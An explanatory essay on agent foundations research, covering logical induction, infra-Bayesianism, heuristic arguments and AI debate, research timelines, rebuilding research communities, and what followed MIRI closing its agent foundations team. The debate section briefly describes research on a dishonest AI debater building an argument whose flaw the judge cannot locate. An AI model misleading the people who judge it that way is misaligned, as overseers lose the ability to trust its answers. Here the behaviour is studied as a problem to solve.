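Five people went from a published agenda to a substantial theorem in less than two years. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and most of its guarantees hold only eventually, with no limit on how long that takes. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach from beliefs to decisions in 2023. Ten years after the original theorem, no working AI system is known to use it.

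### Infra-Bayesianism and the learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy published the learning-theoretic agenda in July 2018. She wanted to prove guarantees about learning agents, much as computer scientists prove limits on how many errors an algorithm will make. One obstacle is that a standard Bayesian agent starts with a list of complete descriptions of the world, and its guarantees generally assume that a true one is on the list. An agent smaller than the world can't hold a complete description of it.

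In 2020 Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism, which lets a hypothesis be a whole set of probability distributions. The agent can then make firm predictions about some things and leave others open. It chooses the policy π that does best under the worst distribution μ in the set C:

max over π of (min over μ in C of the expected value of π under μ)

A puzzle Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 illustrates this. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and a correct bet on the colour of the next ball pays $90. A bet on red is worth $30 on average, while a bet on black could be worth anywhere from $0 to $60 on average, so the agent bets on red.

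*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves upper and lower bounds on regret, the reward an agent loses while it is still learning, for agents whose hypotheses leave part of the world unspecified. In two simplified settings, its bounds improve on earlier ones. The paper does not address how much computation the learning would take, so an engineer couldn't yet run it on a large problem. Two people did most of the central work over these seven years, with a few collaborators, and the work has no known application.

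### Heuristic arguments

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, in 2021. In November 2022, he, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu published *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, which starts from how mathematicians estimate things they can't prove. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime. If n being prime were independent of n + 2 being prime, about one number in (ln n)² would start a pair of primes two apart, and there would be infinitely many such pairs. A better estimate corrects for known connections, such as the fact that n and n + 2 are either both even or both odd.

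ARC's researchers want a general procedure that makes estimates like this and revises them when someone points out a connection they left out. They hope to apply it to a neural network's internal calculations, which might let them estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic, even if the behaviour is too rare to turn up in any test. The 2022 paper listed conditions the procedure should meet but did not find a procedure that met them all.

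Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried a related idea on small language models in 2024. They estimated the probability of outputs so rare that ordinary sampling would usually miss them, some with odds of about one in a billion. A method that modelled the network's internal activity beat ordinary sampling, but a more sophisticated form of sampling did better still. In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of networks that serve as test cases for explaining a network completely. Each has fewer than 1,500 parameters, while large language models have many billions. ARC's main papers on the subject have between two and five authors.

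### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in May 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person decides who won. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone can recognise it when the opposing system points it out.

They supported this with complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. A judge with limited time can check a single system's answer if it has a short proof, as a completed sudoku does. Irving and colleagues showed that two perfect debaters could help the same judge settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes working out who wins certain long games. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than the class of problems whose answers have short proofs. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which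 the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with randomly chosen pixels and 88.9 per cent with pixels that two debaters chose.

The 2018 proof let the honest debater use unlimited computing power. Beth Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that a dishonest debater could make a long argument whose flaw neither side could locate. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a version that an honest debater could win with a realistic amount of computing. To deal with the hidden flaws, the same three proposed prover–estimator debate in 2025, in which one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other assigns each part a probability. Their guarantee requires that the final answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proved in 2026 that the judge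 needs to inspect only a small part of a debate, and that this part grows very slowly as the problem gets larger.

Meanwhile, other researchers tested simpler versions on language models. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories the judges hadn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent without one. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks that year. Debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks.

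| Line of work | Posed | Main theorem | First test on language models | Known practical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | 2014 | 2016 | None known | None |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2018 | 2025 | None known | None |
| Heuristic arguments | 2022 | No general procedure yet | 2024 | None |
| Debate | 2018 | 2018, with later repairs | By 2024 | None known |

Debate got furthest towards practical use, probably because the original proposal described what engineers should do with a model. Engineers then mostly had to wait for models that could argue well, while theorists kept repairing the proof. Logical induction had a strong theorem early but no method that engineers could try.

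### What the successes leave out

Most of the measured delays come from ideas that worked. Every invention on Potter's list exists, and a research article that never led to a patent has no distance to one. Such data can show how long success takes when it comes, but not how often it comes. The foundation needs both. If q is the chance that a programme ever produces something usable, and F(t) is the share of successful programmes that do so within t years, then

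chance of a usable result within t years = q × F(t)

If half of all successful programmes deliver within 20 years, and the foundation thinks its theorists have a 30 per cent chance of ever succeeding, it should put the chance of a usable result by 2046 at 15 per cent.

Unfinished programmes, like unsolved conjectures, provide some evidence about lead times. The four lines of work have run for about 12, 8, 4 and 8 years, or 32 years in total, without producing a method that engineers are known to rely on. If each had the same chance of success every year and the average wait were ten years, the probability of 32 years without a success would be about 4 per cent. With an average wait of 20 years it would be 20 per cent, and with 50 years about 53 per cent. This is evidence against a short average wait, but it is weaker if the work has much serial depth, because a programme then can't succeed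 in its early years. It also doesn't show whether a programme needs 50 years or will never work.

Long delays can also mean that nobody was trying. Potter gives the example of the maser, the forerunner of the laser. Physicists had known for over 30 years that atoms can be stimulated to emit radiation, and engineers were familiar with feedback oscillators, before Charles Townes combined the two in 1951. The historian Joan Bromberg thought that physicists and engineers hadn't known enough about each other's fields for the combination to seem natural. A funder who assumed that the problem required 30 years of work would have badly overestimated the time needed.

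Crawford (2022), who writes about the history of progress, similarly argues that an invention needs a market as well as technical feasibility. A theory of when to trust an AI system's successor had few potential users before AI systems could help design their successors. This lack of demand may explain some of the delay so far, and that part of the delay would shrink once companies wanted such a theory.

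Effort is therefore a fairer measure than calendar time, though a rough one. Logical induction took about ten researcher-years (five authors for two years), and the results on regret took about fourteen (two people from 2018 to 2025). The foundation's five theorists would match either total within three years.

### From four years to nearly forty

A programme that succeeds might take from about four years to nearly 40 to get from a published question to a result in use. This crude range is the sum of two stages. Getting from a published question to a substantial theorem took two years for logical induction and seven for the regret bounds. Getting from a theorem to its use took two years for differential privacy and about 30 for zero-knowledge proofs, which is also Adams's longest lag. The range is based on a few chosen cases, and a programme that needs several theorems in a row, or is still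 looking for the right question, could take longer.

The theorists' estimate of ten years is possible but towards the quick end. To meet it, they would need a theorem within a few years and a company ready to use it. If the theorem took seven years, as the regret bounds did, and came into use after the ten-year lag that Adams found for academic technology, engineers would have the result in 2043, in time for AI that arrives in 2045. With the 20-year lag that Adams found for academic research in general, they would have it in 2053, eight years too late.

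## How research communities are built and lost

The foundation assumed it would already have theorists when it estimated that the research would take ten years. If it closes the programme and decides in 2031 to restart it, it must first find or train new ones, which takes three years in the earlier example. Three years may be enough if mathematicians from other fields can learn the subject quickly. If they have to learn it from experienced theorists, and most of those have left, rebuilding the group could take longer than the research.

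### How someone becomes a theorist

Theorists start by learning mathematics, which takes years but which universities already teach. For US doctorates in mathematics and statistics in 2024, the median time was 5.3 years from entering the doctoral programme and 6.1 years from starting graduate school, according to *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*, a table from the US government statistics agency NCSES. The median from starting graduate school was 6.3 years in 1974, so the training has barely shortened in half a century, despite computers and electronic journals. A foundation that needs theorists soon can avoid most of this wait by hiring people who already have the degree.

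Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, recruits people with this kind of background. It runs a four-week course in London with twenty day-long modules, one of them on agent foundations, and chooses students mainly for their mathematics. It accepted 16 of 40 applicants for April 2026. One applicant had taken undergraduate calculus and probability and studied some linear algebra and real analysis independently. An organiser said this would probably have been enough. Students who do well can go on to a mentored fellowship. Iliad added three fellowships of 11 to 14 weeks for late 2026 because it thinks timelines are short and wants people to start sooner (Iliad, 2026).

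After the course, the newcomer needs something like an apprenticeship. An experienced researcher suggests a problem, and the newcomer learns from the researcher's reactions which ideas are worth pursuing. MATS, a mentorship programme for AI safety researchers, gave people ten weeks of this in 2024, with an optional four-month extension. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, thought this was too short for people who might start new lines of research, and put the ideal at 12 to 24 months (Kidd, 2024, *Why I funded PIBBSS*).

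MATS staff use the name Connectors for people who link theory with experiments and sometimes found a new research programme, and Iterators for people who quickly run experiments within an existing one. Most Connectors are not pure theorists, but they are the closest match to someone who could lead work in agent foundations. In 2024, yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people in AI safety for MATS and concluded that a good engineer from outside the field might need six months or more to become a useful Iterator. Connectors take years to develop, and hiring them from outside is nearly impossible, because people get better at reasoning about AI safety mostly through long arguments with busy experts.

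Finally, theorists have to learn to choose good problems and supervise others. Hiring managers call the first skill "research taste". After 23 more interviews in late 2025, MATS Research described it as perhaps the hardest skill to cultivate. Interviewees often found three months too short to tell who could work independently and who did well only under close supervision. Their organisations had plenty of junior applicants but too few senior researchers to mentor them, even where they had money for more staff.

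MATS raises money to train researchers, so it has an interest in finding a shortage, and it presents these results as impressions from interviews. Its evidence for a shortage is also mixed, since in 2024 few organisations wanted to hire Connectors while many inexperienced people hoped to become Connectors. The foundation might therefore attract plenty of applicants in 2031, but it would have trouble finding people to teach them and judging which ones were any good.

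Theorists may also develop taste slowly because they seldom find out whether they chose well. Nora Ammann, co-founder of PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, replied to Kidd that she had seen many intriguing theoretical projects come to nothing for lack of feedback. She wanted theorists to test their ideas on existing systems more often. Adam Scholl, another reader, found it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon saying that their work depended on immediate feedback from the systems of their day. Lucas Teixeira, then PIBBSS's research director, answered that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had not benefited from the industrial advances around them.

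If Ammann and Teixeira are right, new theorists could learn faster by working with real models. This would probably help less with questions that today's models can't settle, such as trust in a successor.

### How fast a field can regrow

Suppose a field has 20 senior researchers, meaning people who can lead work and train others, until a funding cut leaves only 4. Each senior produces a quarter of a new senior a year, or one every four years. Training takes four years, and 5 per cent of seniors leave each year. These numbers are invented for illustration. If S(t) is the number of seniors t years after the cut, then

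S(t) = 0.95 × S(t − 1) + 0.25 × S(t − 4)

The first term counts the seniors who stay on from the previous year. The second counts the trainees who started four years ago and have now finished, and it is zero for the first three years because the example assumes that the cut also drove out the existing trainees. In year 4, the 3.43 seniors left from year 3 fall to 3.26, and one new senior trained by the original four brings the total to 4.26.

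Now suppose the field also attracts mathematicians from elsewhere, and that three of them finish retraining each year, starting in year 2. From then on the formula has an extra term:

S(t) = 0.95 × S(t − 1) + 0.25 × S(t − 4) + 3

| Years after the cut | Seniors without outsiders | Seniors with three outsiders a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 9.3 |
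| 4 | 4.3 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 16.1 |
| 6 | 5.6 | 19.97 |
| 7 | 6.2 | 24.3 |
| 10 | 8.9 | over 20 |
| 13 | 12.7 | over 20 |
| 16 | 18.0 | over 20 |
| 17 | 20.3 | over 20 |

Without outsiders, the field keeps shrinking for three years and needs 17 to get back to 20 seniors. With them, it needs about 7. Other assumptions also change the answer a great deal:

| What happens after the cut | First year with 20 seniors again |
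|---|---|
| Four seniors stay, no outsiders | 17 |
| Two seniors stay, no outsiders | 23 |
| Eight seniors stay, no outsiders | 11 |
| Four stay, but each trains half as many people | 35 |
| Four stay, one outsider a year joins | 11 |
| Four stay, three outsiders a year join | 7 |
| Nobody stays, three outsiders a year join | 8 |
| Four stay along with 15 half-trained people, no outsiders | 6 |

The value of keeping four senior researchers depends on whether outsiders can retrain with nobody left in the field to teach them. If three a year can, keeping the four brings the recovery forward by only one year, from year 8 to year 7, and a foundation that believed this could close its programme with little worry. If outsiders need teachers, keeping the four is worth far more than a year, because without them the field may never recover.

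Keeping the trainees helps even more than attracting outsiders. In a field of 20 seniors, 15 people would be part-way through their training when the cut came, and if they all finished, the field would be back to 20 seniors in year 6. Each of the four remaining seniors would have to supervise nearly four trainees, compared with fewer than one before. The people MATS interviewed said that mentoring gets worse if a senior takes on too many juniors, so the recovery would probably be slower.

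How fast alignment research can grow depends heavily on how easily researchers from other fields can move into it, and there is some evidence that good ones can do useful work quickly. In 2024 PIBBSS ran a three-month fellowship for twelve people, most of whom had doctorates in other fields. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, extended part of singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn. Matthew Clarke moved from biomedical research to studying the internal features of AI models. Six of the eight mentors who gave a rating scored the results 7 out of 10 or higher. But PIBBSS also reported that fellows needed more support afterwards, and completing a good three-month project doesn't make someone able to lead a research programme.

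Many people who go through such training stay in AI safety. MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 78 per cent of the 72 who answered were working on alignment, either for an organisation or independently. Only 46 per cent of alumni answered, so if none of the others were working on alignment, the true share would be 36 per cent. MATS later reported that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 alumni were working on AI safety or security. But Kidd says most of them are Iterators, so the figures are mainly evidence that outsiders can learn to do experimental work.

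Conversions are fairly cheap. PIBBSS estimated that $50,000 would support a researcher for six months. At that rate, Kidd's ideal of 12 to 24 months would cost $100,000 to $200,000 a person, and the foundation's $1 million would pay for five to ten people. Getting three new seniors a year would require one in twenty of the sixty people who might pass through three Iliad courses and a PIBBSS fellowship to become senior researchers. Iliad's first course was in April 2026, so nobody can know yet how many of its students will end up leading theoretical work, though one in twenty seems a modest share. About fifteen researchers helped write the course, so a field that had lost most of its seniors might struggle to run one.

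### When the money stops for a month

In the model, losing the money also means losing the trainees. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens after short funding delays in American biomedical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) give laboratories grants called R01s for four or five years, after which the head of the laboratory can apply for renewal. Between 2005 and 2018, the money for about one in five renewed grants arrived more than 30 days late, and half of those delays lasted less than three months.

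Tham and colleagues used tax records to follow about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that depended on a single R01. All the grants were eventually renewed, so the researchers could compare people whose funding arrived late with those whose funding arrived on time, before and after the old grants ran out. After a delay, the chance that someone no longer had US earnings rose by 3 percentage points, an increase of almost 40 per cent, and it stayed higher for at least five years. About half of the additional people who left seem to have moved abroad permanently, and that group was 90 per cent less likely to publish in a given year.

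The increase was 6.1 percentage points for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Tham and colleagues found no effect on where faculty members worked, or on people in laboratories with several R01s, where the head could move salaries to another grant. One laboratory head recalled a technician who had to look for another job during a funding delay and had already started it when the money came.

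Most people stayed. These laboratories averaged about eight members, so a delay led to roughly one additional departure for every four laboratories. But the study covers only grants that were renewed, and closing a programme is a much larger shock than a late payment. Delays of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests the people most likely to leave do so early. If the foundation suspended its programme for a year to reconsider it, it might lose its trainees in the first few months.

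It matters whether agent foundations theorists have one grant or several, because they may depend on only a few funders who read the same forecasts. Kidd noticed in 2024 that the large AI safety funders were moving away from the field. If these funders all leave at once, no other grant will pay the theorists' salaries.

A funder who only wants to avoid losing researchers can cover the gap in their funding. After cuts to American science funding in 2025, the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation set aside $55 million for about 400 postdoctoral researchers, or roughly $137,500 each, according to Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026). Harvey Fineberg, the foundation's retired president, said that charities can "fill gaps, not gulfs". Judging by Tham and colleagues' results, the Moore Foundation chose the right people to help. A foundation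 that can fund two positions might likewise do better to keep one senior theorist and one trainee than two senior theorists.

### When the professors go

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jewish and politically unwanted scientists from German universities. A decade later, Allied bombs destroyed many of the universities' buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses both events to compare the effects of losing people and losing buildings. A department's loss of scientists depended mainly on how many of them the Nazis persecuted, and its loss of buildings depended on where the bombs fell, so neither had much to do with whether its research was already in decline.

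Waldinger found that losing 10 per cent of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings cut output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage than other dismissals, which Waldinger attributes to the stars' role in attracting other good scientists.

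The comparison may not hold for modern physics, because laboratories now depend much more on expensive equipment, but theorists still need little more than colleagues and a place to work. Two of Waldinger's other studies help explain why the damage lasted. He found no sign that scientists who kept their posts became less productive when their colleagues were dismissed. But doctoral students in mathematics whose departments lost good professors were less likely to publish their theses in leading journals or to become professors themselves. The departments lost their ability to recruit and train people, as in the stock-and-flow model.

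The dismissals damaged German departments more than they damaged mathematics, because many of the dismissed scientists carried on working abroad. Richard Courant, for example, left Göttingen and built a leading mathematics institute in New York. If other funders hire the foundation's five theorists, the field loses little when the programme closes. If the theorists take jobs outside research, the result may be closer to what Tham and colleagues found, with the people who left publishing far less. MIRI's former agent foundations team is the closest real example.

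### What stays on paper

Most of what the five theorists know would not appear in their publications. Sociologists call knowledge tacit if nobody has written it down, and perhaps nobody can, so people have to learn it from one another. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) examines how much tacit knowledge goes into designing nuclear weapons, drawing on designers' memories and the history of how the weapons spread.

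The early history of nuclear weapons suggests that building a bomb takes more than instructions. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb in 1945, yet Soviet scientists didn't test their own until 1949. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed their bombs, but Britain didn't test one until 1952. Both countries also had to produce the plutonium, so missing skills don't explain all of the delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would have uninvented the bomb in an important but limited sense. Anyone who started again would have to reinvent part of it.

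An American experiment from the 1960s is evidence to the contrary. The Livermore laboratory hired young physicists with no expertise in nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from public information, as Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts. They produced a design in less than three years, and experts judged that it would have worked, although nobody built it. They had a great advantage over the original designers because they knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how the first ones worked.

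New theorists in 2031 would be somewhere between these two cases. They could read every published theorem and check its proof without building anything or asking the person who wrote it. If the previous group had stated its assumptions clearly, as Demski and colleagues did when they called one of their own assumptions unjustifiable, the newcomers would also know which parts needed more work. Picking up the finished results could take fairly little work.

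Newcomers would have a harder time with unfinished work. A paper describes the approach that succeeded and seldom mentions those that failed, so newcomers might spend years retrying some of them. They also couldn't learn research taste from reading. The foundation wouldn't know whom to hire, either. MATS Research found that organisations rely mostly on recommendations from trusted people who have worked with the candidate, and by 2031 the people who could give these might have lost touch with the field.

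Some of this could be written down before the programme closes. The foundation could pay all five theorists to spend two months recording their failed attempts, half-finished ideas and reasons for preferring some problems to others. At $200,000 a year each, this would cost about $167,000. Someone could then turn the results into a course like Iliad's. This would be a cheap precaution even for a foundation that was sure it wanted to leave. It might not preserve the theorists' judgement, but it would save their successors from repeating some of their mistakes.

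### When newcomers do better

All this assumes that the people who leave were taking the field in a good direction. Soares thought that established researchers often can't see past their own ideas, in which case losing them might do some good. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this in biology in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared small research fields after an eminent scientist died early with similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive.

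After star scientists died, their collaborators published far less in the field, while other people published more. In a 2015 version of the study, which covered 452 deaths, Azoulay and colleagues put the increase at 8.6 per cent. The new papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and many of their authors had not worked in the field before. Azoulay and colleagues suspected that star scientists tend to stay in charge a little too long. But outsiders avoided fields where they would have found it hard to get funding or acceptance for ideas from outside the field.

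This is good evidence that outsiders can replace even outstanding people, and it seems to contradict Waldinger. The results probably differ because of what was left behind. When a leading American biologist died, the grants, journals, students and rival laboratories remained, and newcomers could compete for them. In Germany, departments lost many people at once under a government that kept persecuting scientists. A foundation that replaced its five theorists with five others would create a situation similar to the one Azoulay studied, and might well gain from it. If it stopped funding the subject altogether, newcomers would have nothing to compete for.

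### How neural networks came back

Neural networks are the most famous example of a field that recovered from long disfavour. Many researchers gave up on them around 1970 and again in the 1990s, and they are now the basis of almost all advanced AI. If agent foundations could recover in the same way, the foundation would have less reason to keep the field going. But neural-network research never stopped completely, and a small programme at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) helped keep some of its researchers together.

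CIFAR supports groups of researchers who mostly have jobs elsewhere. It launched its first programme, on AI and robotics, in 1983. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of neural networks, joined in 1987 when he moved from the United States to the University of Toronto. He told CIFAR that he came to Canada partly because of its fellowship, which let him continue his research alongside his teaching. A Canadian government research council also supported him.

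In 2004 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on how brains and machines learn (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Hinton led it for ten years. Yann LeCun was an early member, and he, Hinton and Bengio later shared the Turing Award. In 2005 the group held a week-long summer school for 28 students, and the school now has more than 2,700 alumni. CIFAR has renewed the programme four times, most recently in 2025 (CIFAR, *Learning in Machines & Brains*).

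The programme probably helped by regularly bringing together researchers who took the idea seriously, when most of their colleagues thought they were wasting their time, and by teaching students who might otherwise have chosen a more fashionable subject. In 2006, two years after the programme began, Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train networks with many layers, which revived wider interest. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won a major image-recognition contest by a large margin, and within a few years most researchers in the field had changed their minds.

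It is harder to say what would have happened without CIFAR. Its own staff wrote the history above, and they have an interest in crediting it. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a widely used type of network in 1997 without CIFAR's help, and a Swiss group was also winning image-recognition contests with neural networks in 2011. The 2012 result also depended on fast graphics chips developed for video games and on a huge collection of labelled pictures assembled by Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues. Given those resources, someone would probably have shown within a few years that neural networks worked, even without CIFAR. CIFAR may have brought the recovery forward and made sure that more trained people were ready for it, and even a few years could be valuable if advanced AI is approaching. But nobody has made a similar list of the unfashionable subjects that other patient funders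 supported and that never recovered.

Neural networks had an advantage that agent foundations lacks, because anyone could see their results once computers were fast enough. Sceptics changed their minds when the networks beat other methods on tests the sceptics already accepted. LeCun's networks were also reading handwritten cheques for banks in the 1990s, so companies had a reason to employ some people with the right skills. A theorem about trusting a successor can't beat other methods on a test, and it may take another theorist to recognise that it is important.

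The researchers also had secure jobs. While their subject was out of favour, Hinton and Bengio were professors, and LeCun worked for a large industrial laboratory before becoming a professor too. They kept their salaries and went on teaching students. CIFAR only had to add some money, free time and regular meetings. The foundation's five theorists have no such employers, and if it stops paying them, most will have to find other work. If universities gave some of them permanent posts, the foundation could copy CIFAR and keep the group together for much less than $1 million a year.

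## What happened after MIRI closed its agent foundations team

MIRI stopped employing its agent foundations team at the end of June 2024. Two years later, three former members, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant, were working together again at a new, well-funded nonprofit. All three had carried on with the subject in the meantime, and at least one of them was paid very little for it for several months. Their reunion therefore may not show that the foundation could close its own programme with little lasting harm.

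### Why MIRI gave up the work

MIRI had changed direction several times before. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. He decided this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. Agent foundations became its main work in 2013. From 2017 MIRI put most of its effort into a second, engineering-heavy programme. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this programme had largely failed. The agent foundations researchers continued their work throughout, with smaller-scale support.

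In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. He thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers would make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. The public and politicians had also taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI's staff expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI would now try to persuade governments to agree to a halt. Bourgon thought this was also very unlikely to work, but every other plan he knew of looked worse.

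Short timelines don't fully explain the change. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast put artificial general intelligence, as the forecasting site Metaculus defined it, nine years away, in about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one person who said 52. On those forecasts, a theorist who needed ten years would have had a fair chance of finishing in time.

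Another reason was that Soares and Yudkowsky believed people at today's level of intelligence shouldn't be trying to align smarter-than-human AI at all. They hoped a halt would last long enough for scientists to enhance human intelligence, for example by running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer, and that the enhanced people would then solve alignment. If they were right, extra time alone wouldn't make the existing programme much more promising, because people without enhanced intelligence would still be doing the research.

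At least one colleague disagreed, arguing in a note to the January announcement that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term and that its experience in agent foundations could help regulators develop safety standards. In the announcement, MIRI promised to continue alignment research and expand its research team.

Five months later, MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the agent foundations team was leaving. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, as well as fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity receives and administers donations for a largely independent project. They decided that parting made the most sense, but MIRI didn't explain why it rejected the alternatives.

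### Should an organisation that wants a pause keep research ready?

One reader of the newsletter was surprised that an organisation campaigning for a pause would drop this research. The reader argued that a pause helps because people can use the extra time, and asked why the organisation wouldn't at least sponsor work on the problems that someone will have to solve. Even if enhanced humans did most of that work, they would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to build on. Another reader saw little point in delaying AI by a year if nobody did useful alignment research in that year.

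The strength of this objection depends on how long the pause would last. If governments pause AI development for five years and rebuilding a team of theorists takes three, the new team has only two years for research, while an existing team could use all five. If the pause lasts fifty years, losing three hardly matters. A reader of the January announcement had made the same point about mind uploading, saying that an indefinite pause would leave time to build that field from scratch but a limited or fragile one would not. MIRI was asking for an indefinite halt, so it had less reason to keep a team ready than someone who expected a short pause.

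A member of MIRI's staff answered the objection differently, saying that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, including work that would be valuable only if a pause happened. The staff member thought it was good that agent foundations research existed, but said MIRI's leaders didn't have enough hope in it to keep supporting it. Duleba made a similar point in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* after leaving her job as MIRI's communications manager. She wrote that MIRI had never stopped doing technical alignment research, and that it would need a technical solution because it didn't want to halt AI forever.

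So MIRI accepted the general case for having research ready but rejected this programme as a way of doing it. That is coherent, since any funder has to choose between programmes, but it doesn't explain why MIRI refused fiscal sponsorship. Donors who did have hope in the work would have supplied the money, and MIRI would mainly have handled the administration.

Not everyone who liked the research thought it belonged at MIRI. One supporter drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that this kind of theory should be ready in case AI systems became able to speed it up. The supporter decided not to publish it after talking to the team. With their own organisation, the theorists could raise money and set their agenda without depending on leaders who had lost faith in the work. Donors who disagreed with MIRI's politics might also be more willing to help. The supporter spent several weeks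 trying to arrange this, but the team hadn't settled on a leader or a common agenda, so the most likely short-term solution was an umbrella organisation for separate researchers.

### How Demski paid for his research

Demski had worked on the team full-time since 2017. He began losing research time before it closed. He spent much of the first half of 2024 on MIRI's discussions about the team's future and, later, on looking for grants and jobs.

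That summer he applied to two funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is mainly financed by the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, gave him an early $10,000 but turned down his full application. The Long-Term Future Fund had not given him a definite answer by the time he drafted another request for money, which he planned to post in December. He also asked readers to support him through Patreon, a subscription site, which brought in about $2,000 a month, or about $24,000 a year.

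In the December draft, he asked for $144,000 for the following year, made up of $60 an hour for full-time work and $19,200 for health insurance for himself and a dependant. He thought he could earn at least $100 an hour elsewhere, or $208,000 for the same hours, but he was willing to manage on a total of $100,000.

A private donor then agreed to support Demski, so he didn't post the request. But finding a way to transfer the money without tax problems took about six months and some legal fees. They finally used Manifund, a site that handles donations to individual projects, and Demski expected to receive $100,000 through it. Fiscal sponsorship exists to solve this sort of problem, so the donor could probably have paid him sooner if MIRI had agreed to provide it.

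Demski also wrote in the draft that everyone else who had worked on tiling, the problem of trusting a successor, had moved on to other things. As far as he knew, only he and the students he planned to teach would be working on it. Many of the results and ideas were unpublished, and his main aim for 2025 was to write some of them up. If he had taken a better-paid job that autumn, his former colleagues might have remembered the main ideas, but nobody would have been developing them or preparing them for publication.

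He openly acknowledged reasons against paying him, including that progress had been slow and would probably stay slow, and that research this abstract often takes decades to find an application. He thought more people, especially very talented ones, might help a lot.

In spring 2025 Demski took on four students through AI Safety Camp, a programme where newcomers join an experienced researcher's project. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became his co-authors on *Understanding Trust*. Demski had a draft in 2024, but the paper's proofs about self-modification, described earlier, reached readers only after MIRI had stopped paying for the work. The group was still meeting every week when he posted his *Understanding Trust project update* in January 2026.

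By then he had finished a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, which he called an incremental improvement. The first paper treated self-modification as a special kind of action that always worked as intended. In the second, any action has some probability of disrupting the agent's own reasoning. This is more realistic, since a robot can damage its computer by falling downstairs as well as by rewriting its program. Grants and donations had covered his work for 2025 and 2026, and he was asking for money for 2027.

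Leaving also let Demski work more openly. Some of MIRI's research was secret, and he had come to think that secrecy slowed the work by cutting researchers off from other people's reactions. Once he was independent, he opened some of his research meetings to the public and began posting recordings of others.

### What the others did

Eisenstat's 2025 paper on concepts, *Condensation*, presents a theory of how to organise information into reusable pieces. Its main claim, as *Elementary Condensation* explains it, is roughly that any two agents who divide up the same data well enough will agree on what the concepts are. One difficulty for the water-supply program is that its successor may describe the world in completely different terms, with nothing that obviously corresponds to "safe water". If something like Eisenstat's claim held for real AI systems, people would have a better chance of finding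 the old program's goal inside the new one.

The paper contains forty pages of mathematics, so it might have reached only a small circle of readers. Demski wrote a long review, also called *Condensation*, to popularise it. He said most of his hope for progress on defining agency and alignment came from Eisenstat's theory. At least two other people wrote explanations, including *A summary of Condensation*. So the former colleagues were still building on one another's ideas, though they no longer shared an employer.

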